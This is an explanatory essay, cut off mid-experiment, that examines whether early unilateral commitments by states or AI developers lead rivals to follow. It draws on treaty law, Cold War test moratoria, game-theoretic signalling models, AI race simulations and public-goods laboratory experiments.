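# Do early unilateral binding commitments lead others to follow? Evidence from arms control and AI governance

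## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

In arms control and, more recently, the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a unilateral commitment is a promise or act of restraint that a state or company makes without requiring others to do the same first. For example, a government might stop testing a weapon while its adversary continues, or an AI company might promise to withhold a dangerous model whatever its competitors release. Advocates of such commitments often claim that when one actor binds itself first, others follow, provided that the commitment is costly and credible. An actor caught in a race could then get out of it without negotiating, but if the claim is wrong, binding itself first gives its rivals an advantage.

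The claim runs against ordinary practice in arms control. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent and cheaper to prepare for. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 such agreements since 1713. In her account, a state accepts limits because it expects the same agreement to restrain its adversary. A state that acts unilaterally has no such assurance. The main attractions of unilateral steps are speed and flexibility. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study by Bidgood and Revill (2026) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists the drawbacks: nobody has to reciprocate, the two sides have usually not agreed on a way to check compliance, and a government can quickly reverse a step that it took quickly.

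"Others follow" can mean three things of very different strength. The weakest is that others adopt the words, by publishing a similar policy or voting for a resolution. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites. Sarah Erickson, in the annex to Bidgood and Revill, recounts that the UN General Assembly took up the commitment in a resolution that year and that 54 companies in 17 countries endorsed a statement supporting such pledges. A satellite company gives up nothing by signing. A stronger meaning is that others change their behaviour, by cancelling tests, destroying stocks or delaying a product. The strongest is that the main rival does so, meaning the state or company whose restraint matters most to the first mover. A hundred small states may ban a weapon that none of them owns while the main rival remains a holdout,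 an actor that stays outside after many others have joined.

Followership means that others adopt the same restraint because the first mover did, not merely after it did. A cascade is a series of adoptions in which each one makes the next more likely.

### How a state becomes bound

A binding commitment is one that its maker cannot freely drop, because a law, a treaty, an irreversible act or an outside enforcer prevents it. A political pledge has no such backing, however formally it is made. States usually make binding commitments through treaties, under the rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969).

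Signing a treaty is normally only the first step toward being bound by it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing expresses a willingness to continue the process but does not establish consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing does oblige a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless the state has made clear that it will not join. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a signed treaty as legally binding, usually by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty. The interval between signing and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can often join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

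A treaty does not bind the states that have ratified it until it enters into force. The treaty sets the condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. A conference adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

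Many treaties contain a clause that allows parties to withdraw. Without one, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025, according to *How to control?*, a chapter of an online course on arms control.

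This sequence complicates the claim about first movers because the first state to ratify a treaty may not yet be bound by its terms. If a treaty needs forty ratifications, that state must only avoid undermining the treaty until the fortieth arrives, and even that duty ends if entry into force is unduly delayed. Early ratification is therefore close to a conditional commitment, a promise that holds only if named others do the same, except that a treaty often requires a certain number of states rather than particular ones. Early ratification can still be unilateral towards the state's main rival. Unless the text requires that rival's ratification, the treaty can enter into force without it, and would not bind the rival without its consent.

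States seldom take the more purely unilateral route of binding themselves by public declaration alone. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), guidance from the UN's body of legal experts, says that such a declaration can create a legal obligation if it shows a will to be bound. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can make one, orally or in writing, but its terms must be clear and specific, and if their scope is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. The state cannot then revoke the declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms the declaration set for revocation, how far others have relied on the promise, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally.

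In the leading example, France's president and foreign minister announced in 1974 that France would end atmospheric nuclear tests, and the International Court of Justice held that December that their statements bound France. The standard for a binding statement is high, however. In two 1986 cases, the court found no intention to accept a legal duty in the declarations before it. When the nuclear powers made statements about their weapons in April 1995, states without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements were binding, and the International Law Commission thought the content of the statements supported that doubt.

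### How a company becomes bound

Companies cannot ratify treaties, but they have rough equivalents. The loosest is a company's own policy. Whoever adopted it, whether management or the board, can rewrite it, and the main penalty is embarrassment, although a regulator may treat a public promise that the company secretly breaks as deception. The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers belong here. (A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and a safety framework is its published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.)

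A contract adds a party who can sue, such as a customer, an investor or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company). But the parties can generally agree to amend or end the contract, and outsiders who relied on it often have no standing to object.

A company's charter, its founding document, is harder to change because an amendment ordinarily needs a shareholder vote. How much harder depends on who holds the shares, since a founder with most of the votes can decide the outcome alone. Law is the firmest of the four because a company cannot repeal a statute. But a statute normally binds the company's domestic competitors too, and in that case the government has gone first, relative to other governments, rather than the company.

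### From revocable statement to irreversible act

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not exploit a decisive military advantage gained through AI. The paper distinguishes costly signals, which attach costs to a choice, from what it calls foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action difficult or impossible. The difference is one of degree, and commitments can be roughly ranked by how hard they are to undo.

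| Form | For a state | For a company | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Speech or political pledge | Public promise | Another statement |
| Policy or moratorium | Declared halt to testing | Safety framework | A new decision by the same leadership |
| Promise with legal force | Declaration intended to bind | Contract | Release by the other side, a recognised legal ground, or liability for breach |
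| Formal rule | Ratified treaty in force | Charter or statute | Notice and withdrawal; a shareholder vote; a new law |
| Irreversible act | Destroying weapons and the plants that make them | Destroying a trained model | Rebuilding, with the time and money that takes |

(A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, usually temporary and reversible.)

The table ranks commitments by how hard they are to exit, not by how long they last. An American law of October 1992 halted nuclear testing for one year, and Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has kept to the moratorium ever since. But five states have left the Mine Ban Treaty, which is two rows lower and so ranked as harder to exit. Even the commitment in the last row may not be permanent. South Africa ended its nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and became the first country to eliminate all of its nuclear capabilities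 unilaterally, but dismantling its bombs did not erase the knowledge of how to build them.

### Cost without credibility, and the reverse

The claim requires a commitment to be both costly and credible, two properties that people often treat as one. A costly signal is an act that would be too burdensome for an insincere actor to imitate. A credible commitment is one that others expect the actor to keep.

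The nuclear test moratorium that Mikhail Gorbachev began in August 1985 involved a sacrifice but had little credibility. The Soviet Union went 19 months without a nuclear test while the United States conducted more than 20. US officials nonetheless suspected propaganda, because the moratorium had no agreed verification and they remembered that Nikita Khrushchev had begun one in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. They also doubted that the Soviets were giving anything up. Ronald Reagan told reporters that they had already "finished their tests". This doubt makes the example imperfect but still instructive, because a sacrifice cannot work as a signal unless the rival recognises it as one.

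One of the American nuclear cuts of 1991 suggests that a commitment can be credible even when the government making it gives up little. The cancelled weapon was a short-range missile for tactical aircraft, and President Bush's own national security adviser thought it "a terrible program". Gorbachev seems to have had no trouble believing in the cuts, even though an insincere government could have cancelled a weapon it did not want just as easily.

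Bidgood and Revill recommend that states hoping for reciprocation take steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. The advice is sensible, but it rests on three cases, which they say do not generalise.

The historical record also contains few commitments that were both fully unilateral and legally binding. Many of the famous unilateral steps were never binding. Gorbachev could end his moratorium by decision, neither side ever wrote the 1991 cuts in tactical weapons into a treaty, and the American pledge on anti-satellite tests remains political. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 by presidential decision, and the treaty came later. The evidence on binding commitments therefore comes mostly from ratifications, which tend to be only partly unilateral because the obligation often does not take effect until other states ratify too.

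### Why sequence does not prove influence

If one state halts a weapons programme in January and its rival halts in June, the timing fits the claim but also fits several other explanations.

When one state appears to follow another's commitment, both may have responded to the same shock, such as a budget crisis, an accident or evidence that the weapon is of little use. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral initiatives may be more viable once weapons development has levelled off. A state that has finished modernising has less to lose by stopping, whether or not its rival stopped first. Two years after Nixon's announcement on biological weapons, Washington and Moscow released identical draft treaties, but other factors may also explain their agreement. Britain had already proposed a ban, Soviet relations with China were deteriorating, and both superpowers wanted progress in nuclear talks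 that they considered more important.

Alternatively, the first mover may have gone first because it expected others to make the same commitment anyway. If diplomats learn in private that a rival is ready to stop, their state gives up little by stopping early and looks generous. The expectation of the rival's restraint then explains the first move. This explanation may apply especially to ratifications, because states that have negotiated a text together already know a good deal about one another's intentions, and the order in which they ratify may reflect little more than the speed of their parliaments.

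Followers may also be responding to someone other than the first mover. A powerful ally may press them, campaigners may embarrass them, or customers may begin to demand what the first mover offers. A company that publishes a safety framework after a law requires one has not followed its competitor. Cases are harder to judge when the first mover's example helped the campaigners or legislators, because it then influenced the follower indirectly.

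Dates can also mislead in the opposite direction, because influence may be slow. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another test moratorium, for one year. The physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, holds that it prompted the bipartisan bill that led to the American testing halt of 1992. His account is better evidence than a pair of dates because historians can check whether the Soviet announcement prompted the bill.

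Good evidence helps establish what the follower would have done without the first move. Records of the follower's deliberations can help if officials cite that move as a reason when they aren't trying to please an audience. Comparing otherwise similar actors, only some of whom were exposed to the first move, can also help. Experiments make this comparison most cleanly because the researcher decides who moves first, but the stakes are small. A collection of success stories helps least because unilateral steps that nobody followed are easy to forget.

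### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to a nuclear moratorium, a treaty ratification and a company's safety policy.

1. What did the first mover give up? The answer should be something it wanted and could otherwise have had.
2. How hard was the commitment to undo? What counts is the position on the day it was made, and not how long it happened to last.
3. Who followed? Signing a statement and changing behaviour need separate counts.
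4. Did the main rival follow? A long list of other names does not answer this.
5. Did the followers keep to it? A restraint that lapses once it begins to hurt is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

A single case with five favourable answers would not establish the claim, because testing the proviso about cost and credibility requires comparing cases. If rivals follow low-cost, revocable steps about as often as costly, binding ones, then cost and credibility do not explain why they follow.

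## Theory: when a rival has reason to follow

A rival deciding whether to follow has to judge both how likely the first mover's restraint is to last and how much the rival could gain by racing on if it did. People who argue about first movers tend to focus on the first judgement and neglect the second. A small numerical example can separate the two.

Suppose two states are developing the same weapon, and one, the leader, announces that it will stop. The other, the follower, can stop too or keep racing. The table shows how much the follower values each outcome; only the relative sizes of the numbers matter.

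| | Leader's restraint holds | Leader goes back to racing |
|---|---|---|
| Follower stops | 4 | 0 |
| Follower races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the follower values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the leader holds back at 3, racing when both race at 2, and stopping alone at 0. If the follower believes the leader's restraint will hold with probability p, stopping has an expected value of 4p and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. The follower therefore stops if p is above 2/3. For example, it keeps racing if it gives the leader's promise a 60% chance of holding, but stops if it gives it 70%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The obstacle to mutual restraint is mistrust, which a binding commitment reduces directly by raising p.

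If the 3 is changed to 5, the follower's best outcome is to race while the leader holds back. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p and stopping is worth 4p, so racing is better for any probability p. Even a follower that is certain the leader will keep its word gets 5 by racing and 4 by stopping, so more credibility doesn't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. An unconditional commitment even makes things worse for the leader, because it guarantees the follower 5 for racing.

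So if a credible first move that requires sacrifice does nothing except build trust, it can lead others to follow only in rivalries that resemble the first table. Whether a particular rivalry resembles that table is often the main question, and making the commitment cannot answer it.

The leader also takes a risk. Suppose it has the same payoffs as the follower, and the alternative to going first is mutual racing, worth 2. Going first gives it 4 if the follower joins and 0 if not, so it needs a better than even chance of being followed. A commitment that is hard to undo raises the follower's trust, but it also keeps the leader at 0 for longer if nobody follows.

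The threshold of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. It equals what the follower loses if the leader breaks its word (2 − 0), divided by the sum of that loss and what the follower gains by joining a leader that keeps its word (4 − 3). OpenAI's summary of policy research, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), lists five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and each corresponds to p or to a payoff in the table. High trust means a high p. A shared upside raises the 4, and low exposure to a careless competitor raises the 0. Low advantage from cutting corners reduces the 3. A shared downside, such as an accident that discredits the whole industry, reduces the 2 and probably the 3 as well. Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

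OpenAI illustrates low exposure with lead-free solder. European rules required it in electronics, so a manufacturer that kept using lead could not undercut the others in that market. OpenAI's work assumes that developers are more likely to take precautions when they are confident that competitors will do the same. The first table rests on the same assumption. OpenAI also acknowledges that a company may rush a product out for fear that others will beat it to market.

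### What a condition adds

A conditional commitment can work where an unconditional one fails. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) gives an everyday example: a driver may let another car into the lane only if the other driver commits to continuing across it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the leader says that it will stop if the follower stops and race if the follower races. The follower can no longer get 5 by racing while the leader stops. If it believes the leader, its options are 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual racing, so it stops.

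The leader has in effect promised to stay stopped if the follower stops, and threatened to race if it doesn't. The threat is easy to believe, because a leader in a prisoner's dilemma wants to race anyway once the other side does. The promise is harder to believe, because once the follower has stopped, the leader could race alone and get the payoff of 5. If the follower is sure of the threat, it has reason to stop only if it thinks the promise is more likely than not to hold (4q must exceed 2, where q is the probability that it will). The binding part of the commitment should therefore be the promise to stay stopped.

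Repetition can replace a formal condition. Suppose both sides choose again every year, and each stops only as long as the other does. A side that cheats gains 1 in the year of cheating (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later year (2 instead of 4). If the other side notices at once, cheating leaves a side worse off as long as it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. If discovery takes a further year, the cheater gets 5 for two years, and both sides will keep stopping only if each values next year's payoff at about 58% of this year's or more.

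A temporary moratorium can combine the two forms. The leader stops unilaterally but announces that it will resume unless the rival joins by a certain date. The deadline limits how long the leader can receive the payoff of 0.

### Telling sincere leaders from insincere ones

In the first table, trust is the obstacle. A sincere leader always keeps its restraint, while an insincere one resumes racing as soon as the follower has stopped. If the follower thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the leader is sincere, it races, because 0.4 is well below the 2/3 it needs to stop.

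In a hypothetical group of 100 such leaders, 40 are sincere, and all 40 would send a certain signal. If 20 of the 60 insincere leaders would send it too, exactly 2/3 of the 60 signals the follower sees are sincere. The signal therefore persuades the follower only if fewer than one in three insincere leaders would imitate it. If half of them would, the follower's belief that a leader who sends the signal is sincere rises only to 57%. If one in ten would, it reaches 87%.

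The test is harder to pass when the rival starts with less trust or when a sincere leader may lose office. If the rival's starting belief that the leader is sincere is 0.1, the signal works only if fewer than one in 18 insincere leaders would copy it, so the rivals who most need reassurance are the hardest to reassure. If the starting belief is the original 0.4 but a sincere leader's restraint has only an 80% chance of lasting, the signal works only if fewer than about 13% of insincere leaders would copy it.

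A signal that lowers every leader's payoff by the same amount cannot single out the sincere ones, because insincere leaders gain more from being believed. A sincere leader goes from mutual racing to mutual restraint, which raises its payoff from 2 to 4. An insincere leader's payoff rises from 2 to 5, because it plans to race while the follower holds back. Both would send a signal that lowers their payoff by less than 2, and neither would send one that lowers it by more than 3. If the reduction is between 2 and 3, only the insincere leader would send the signal.

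It works better to penalize only leaders that break the promise. A penalty of 1.5 for resuming lowers the insincere leader's payoff from 5 to 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint. Even an insincere leader then has reason to keep its word, and a sincere leader incurs no penalty.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes these two kinds of cost in war and diplomacy as tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to a later penalty, typically punishment by a domestic audience, if they fail to follow through. They sink costs by bearing them in advance, for example by mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

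His result is about threats, however, and may not hold for promises of restraint. A state that is more determined to fight has more reason to pay for mobilising, so the sunk cost can distinguish it from a state that is bluffing. With a promise of restraint, as the example shows, a state that intends to deceive may have more to gain than a sincere one, and so more reason to make the costly gesture.

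Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types of signal differ both in when the signaller takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what the signaller does later. Combining these differences gives four types. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*.

| Type | When the signaller pays | Does keeping the commitment change the bill? | An AI example from CSET |
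|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only those who back down pay | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: follow-through recovers some of the outlay | Investment in more interpretable models |

Quek's example of an instalment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country, while building the base was a sunk cost. A company that holds back a finished product, as Anthropic did with its first Claude model, similarly loses revenue month by month. A bomb shelter is a reducible cost, because the state pays for it now but recovers part of the expense if it carries out its threat and goes to war. Quek also stressed that real signals usually mix these types of cost. Mobilising troops, for example, costs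 money at once and may also tie a leader's hands, because the public is watching.

*Decoding Intentions* defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. Strictly, that covers only the types of signal in which the loss depends on what the sender does later. It excludes a testing facility, which costs the same whether or not its owner later releases a dangerous model. Building one may show that a company has money and cares about appearances, but an insincere company could show that too.

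In practice, governments may avoid tying their hands, the type of commitment that theory favours. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states usually refuse to tie their hands when they commit themselves to war, and would rather sink costs. They want to be able to stay out of the wrong war, and every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language loose enough to let them. His evidence concerns commitments to fight, but he expects actors elsewhere to weigh credibility against flexibility in the same way, with results that depend on the stakes. A state considering restraint would most want to keep the freedom to resume if its rival breaks out, so it would probably include an escape clause.

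The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled when reassurance can succeed despite these problems. He found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Scrapping weapons may be such a risk, because a state that plans to exploit its rival needs those weapons for its plan, while a state that wants peace loses some insurance. If the insincere leader would lose 3.5 by scrapping them and the sincere leader would lose 1, only the sincere leader goes ahead, because the insincere one has just 3 to gain.

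Scholars disagree about how often such a signal exists. Offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, describe the opposing view that peaceful states should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that it is too risky to make. The example partly supports both views. A suitable signal exists if sending it would hurt insincere states more than sincere ones, but this is not guaranteed.

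### Following for reasons other than trust

This section has so far assumed that the follower knows its own payoffs and doubts only the leader. The follower may also be unsure whether the race is worth winning. The economist Benjamin Hermalin modelled a leader who knows more than the rest of a team about how much their joint effort will yield. Telling them that hard work is worthwhile would not convince them, because the leader gains from their effort either way. The leader instead takes on the burden of working hard first, and the others infer from this that the work is worthwhile.

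Restraint could carry information in the same way. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to the follower, while racing against a restrained leader is worth 5 if the technology is safe and 1 if it is dangerous. If the follower puts the chance of danger at 20%, racing is worth 4.2 on average, slightly more than restraint. If the most advanced developer then stops, and this raises the follower's estimate above 25%, racing is worth less than 4. A small change in the estimate is therefore enough to make the follower stop too, provided it trusts the leader to stay stopped. But Hermalin's leader shares a team's output with its followers, and a rival does not. A rival may stop because it is out of money, or may pretend to be alarmed so that others slow down. Its stopping is evidence of danger only if it knows more than the follower and would not have stopped for some other reason.

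During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed dividing the risk through graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps, carries them out on schedule, and invites the other to respond. If the other does, the first side takes larger steps. It keeps enough force to defend itself throughout. Suppose a leader divides its restraint into ten equal steps. If the first step goes unanswered, the leader is 0.2 worse off, whereas it would have lost 2 by stopping altogether. If a rival that answers the first step will answer them all, the first step is worthwhile as long as the chance of an answer is at least about one in eleven.

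Osgood's GRIT strategy replaces one large gamble with a sequence of smaller ones, and is most useful if each response from the rival tells the leader something about the next. That assumption is optimistic, since a rival could match the small steps and cheat on a large one. Small steps are also easy to fake, so the early ones carry little information. Osgood also wanted the first side to persist for a while without a response, which is riskier than taking a single step.

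In a threshold model, each actor joins once enough others have, so late joiners need neither trust nor information from the first mover. For example, ten firms might be deciding whether to adopt a safety standard. One adopts it regardless, the second does so once one other has, the third once two have, and so on, so the first adoption brings in all ten. If the second firm instead waits for two others, the process stops at one, even though the other nine firms and the first adopter's credibility are unchanged.

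A rival does better by joining than by staying out when outsiders lose customers, partners or access to a market. OpenAI gives the example of USB connectors, where a producer that departs from the standard makes a product that won't fit most devices. A safety standard doesn't automatically penalize outsiders in this way, because a model trained without safeguards still runs on the same computers. Governments or large customers may have to create the penalty. The main rival may also be large enough to supply its own market, and could then stay out even after everyone else has joined.

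### When restraint makes others do less

The economist Michael Hoel studied a case in which one country's emissions cut leads others to emit more. In his model, countries share a pollution problem, and each chooses its emissions according to how much damage one more tonne would do. If each extra tonne does much more damage when total emissions are higher, a cut by one country reduces the harm from the next tonne, so the others emit more. If a cut of ten tonnes leads them to add four, total emissions fall by only six. If the countries later negotiate, the early cut can change their bargaining positions enough that total emissions end up higher than if the first country had not acted.

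The reasoning assumes that others respond to marginal damage and treat the first country's cut as fixed. Making the cut more credible does not help, because the more certain others are of it, the more safely they can relax their own efforts. An arms race can work similarly if the leader's restraint makes a small arsenal more effective, or if one company's pause sends its customers to another. In the example, the leader's restraint has raised the follower's 3 to a 5.

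Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit arms because inspections that detect cheating can also expose military weaknesses. They note that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the rarity, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. But an inspection that shows a base to be free of forbidden weapons may also show how to attack it. A workable deal needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

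Their model makes the first requirement precise. One state may secretly invest in arms, and the other may detect it. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the state has no reason to cheat if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt, and k is the attempt's cost. G is what the state gains by arming successfully, compared with its position after being punished. S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, which the cheater would put at risk. With λ = 0.1, k = 0.5, S = 5 and G = 20, the other side needs at least a 22% chance per round of detecting an attempt. If G doubles to 40, the required chance rises to 67%. Limits on decisive weapons therefore need much closer inspection than limits on marginal ones, and closer inspection reveals more secrets.

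Iraq shows that even a state that has suspended its weapons programmes may fail to convince others if it fears inspections. It had halted its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow the regime. Others doubted that it had stopped, and their doubt contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

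The theory fits these cases well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them for their varied settings, not to represent arms control as a whole. The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In the main model only one side can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book adds that social unrest or a change of leader can create the uncertainty that makes agreement possible. If a rival stops soon after a first mover, the reason could therefore be a change in the rival's own government.

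Verification is difficult for both sides of a unilateral commitment. The follower needs to see that the leader has stopped, and a leader whose promise is conditional needs to see whether the follower has stopped too. The leader can open itself to inspection without waiting for an agreement, which may reassure the follower, but then only the leader gives up secrecy.

### Models of AI races

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models safety promises between competing developers. Two developers at a time race toward a large prize. Taking precautions costs money and slows a developer down. In the main simulations, a developer that ignores them moves 1.5 times as fast, but if it wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. Developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than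 calculate the best move.

In the model without commitments, when careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, developers as a group do better with precautions once the chance of disaster passes about 33%. But developers copy more successful rivals, and this favours carelessness until the chance passes about 78%. Below 33%, Han and colleagues consider risk-taking good for everyone, so they think a rule that punishes it across the board does harm.

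They then let each pair of developers agree in advance to be safe. The agreement stands only if both accept it, and a developer that accepts and then cheats is slowed down as a sanction. A developer that refuses can take risks without penalty. When the chance of disaster is low, developers that openly take risks dominate. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful developers keep their agreements, punish cheats and take no precautions when facing a rival that refuses to commit. In the upper part, developers that are safe without any agreement take over. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing. If punishing hurts the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers commit and cheat anyway.

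This result supports conditional commitments with sanctions, but it offers little evidence about going first, because no developer in the model does so. The model also assumes that developers can detect a breach and slow the rival down in response. A disaster in the model destroys only the careless winner's gains, with no losses for careful developers or the public. Low-risk racing would look less benign if the model included their losses.

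*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a more extreme race, between states. An adversary that sees a decisive American lead in AI as a threat to its survival may attack first, and America's commitment is meant to prevent that attack. This requires less than getting the adversary to follow, since a reassured adversary could decide not to attack and still continue its own AI programme.

Even so, the paper finds that a promise is very hard to make credible in the strictest case, where everyone knows that the United States will have overwhelming power. The reward for breaking the promise then becomes enormous. In the numerical example, the insincere leader's payoff might rise from 5 to 50, and the penalty would then have to rise from 1.5 to more than 46. The audiences meant to impose that penalty may also fail to do so, because other countries can hardly punish a state that no longer needs them,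 and American voters may not object to a broken promise that benefits America. Sunk and instalment costs fail because, as already explained, an aggressive government has more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. Intentions may also change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

According to the paper, reducible costs are more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow that it would recover if it kept its commitment and forfeit if it did not. The sums would have to be large enough to matter to a country that AI had made far richer, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

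A commitment is more likely to work when the adversary is unsure of the danger. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it in this way. Suppose it puts the probabilities of these three things at 50%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before. It then sees a 10% chance of all three, and a commitment that lowers the last figure somewhat may be enough to prevent an attack. The restraint also needs to last only until the adversary expects to catch up.

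Foreclosure guarantees, such as building AI systems that cannot or will not help with an attack, would avoid the problem of incentives. But the adversary would have to verify both that the systems it knows of meet the guarantee and that no secret ones exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the second check might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware inside the United States, the sort of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

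## Experiments with players and survey respondents

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player gains nothing by following a first mover, however credible. People in laboratory experiments are somewhat less selfish, and economists have measured how far they follow, mostly with a design called leading by example.

In a typical version, four players each receive 25 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who contributed it. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 on each token, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Each player ends with 25 tokens if nobody contributes and 40 if everyone contributes everything. In some groups, all four decide at once. In others, a randomly chosen leader decides first, and the other three see the amount before they choose. The same group plays repeatedly, usually for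 10 to 20 rounds.

The leader has already contributed when the followers respond, so they do not have to trust the leader to follow through. In the earlier example, this corresponds to p = 1, at least for that round. These experiments can show whether people follow restraint they are certain of, but not whether credibility affects their decision to follow.

Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, used groups of this kind over 16 rounds. Players contributed more with a leader than without one, and more still when the leader could exclude members. It made no significant difference whether one player kept the role or the players took turns. But when groups could decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better.

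### How far followers follow

*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the individual decisions from 14 such experiments, 11 of which also included groups without a leader. In those 11, which had 369 groups, players without a leader gave 38% of their tokens on average, and having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points. Across all 14, leaders gave 60% and followers 48%. However, Yu and Kocher (2020) cite several experiments in which the effect of having a leader was weak and not statistically significant.

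A second meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), estimates that followers contribute about 79% as much as the leader. They would have given most of that without a leader. If players give 38% when nobody leads and 48% when somebody does, the leader accounts for roughly ten points of the 48.

Players also follow bad examples. In the simplest estimate by Eisenkopf and Kölpin, followers give about 77% of their tokens when the leader gives everything and only 9% when the leader gives nothing. That 9% is far less than players give without a leader. These figures probably overstate the leader's influence, because leaders were picked at random but chose how much to give. A leader in a generous group may give more because the others gave more in the previous round.

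Leaders also earn less than their followers. Everyone shares the pot equally, so a leader who gives 12 points more than the followers ends up with 12 points less. Compared with players in a leaderless group, leaders roughly break even and followers gain. With four players and the average contributions above, a player in a leaderless group finishes a round with about 123% of the starting tokens, a leader with 122% and a follower with 133%. Eichenseer likewise found that leaders benefit less than followers and that few players are willing to lead.

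Contributions fall over the rounds, with or without a leader. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate a decline of about one percentage point per round in leaderless groups and about half that in groups with leaders. This difference is no longer significant when they exclude one of the experiments, but contributions are still higher with a leader. Leaders' contributions did not fall faster than followers' did.

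### Restraint from doing harm, and whether its cost matters

Giving to a pot is an imperfect model of arms control, where restraint means not doing something that would benefit oneself and hurt others. *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003) used a game closer to that situation. Twelve groups of five played ten rounds with a leader and ten without, in varying order. The leaders worked for the researchers, who told them to set very good examples. Followers put 13% less into the harmful option when there was a leader (the working paper of the same title has 15%). The leaders benefited from this, but not enough to recover the full cost of leading.

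Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2011), in *Leading by Example to Protect the Environment*, then tested the "costly" half of the claim directly. They put 95 Norwegian students into 19 groups of five. Each student divided 20 tokens between a polluting project, which paid 0.7 per token, and a clean one, which paid 0.4. Every token in the polluting project also cost each member of the group 0.1. Moving a token to the clean project therefore cost its owner 0.2 and saved the other four players a total of 0.4. Each player earned 8 if all five put all their tokens in the clean project and 4 if all five put them in the polluting one. A player who polluted alone earned 12, and one who stayed clean alone earned nothing.

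For ten rounds, the leader had the same payoffs as the other players. In the other ten, the leader earned 0.6 from the clean project and so lost nothing by showing restraint, which all the players knew.

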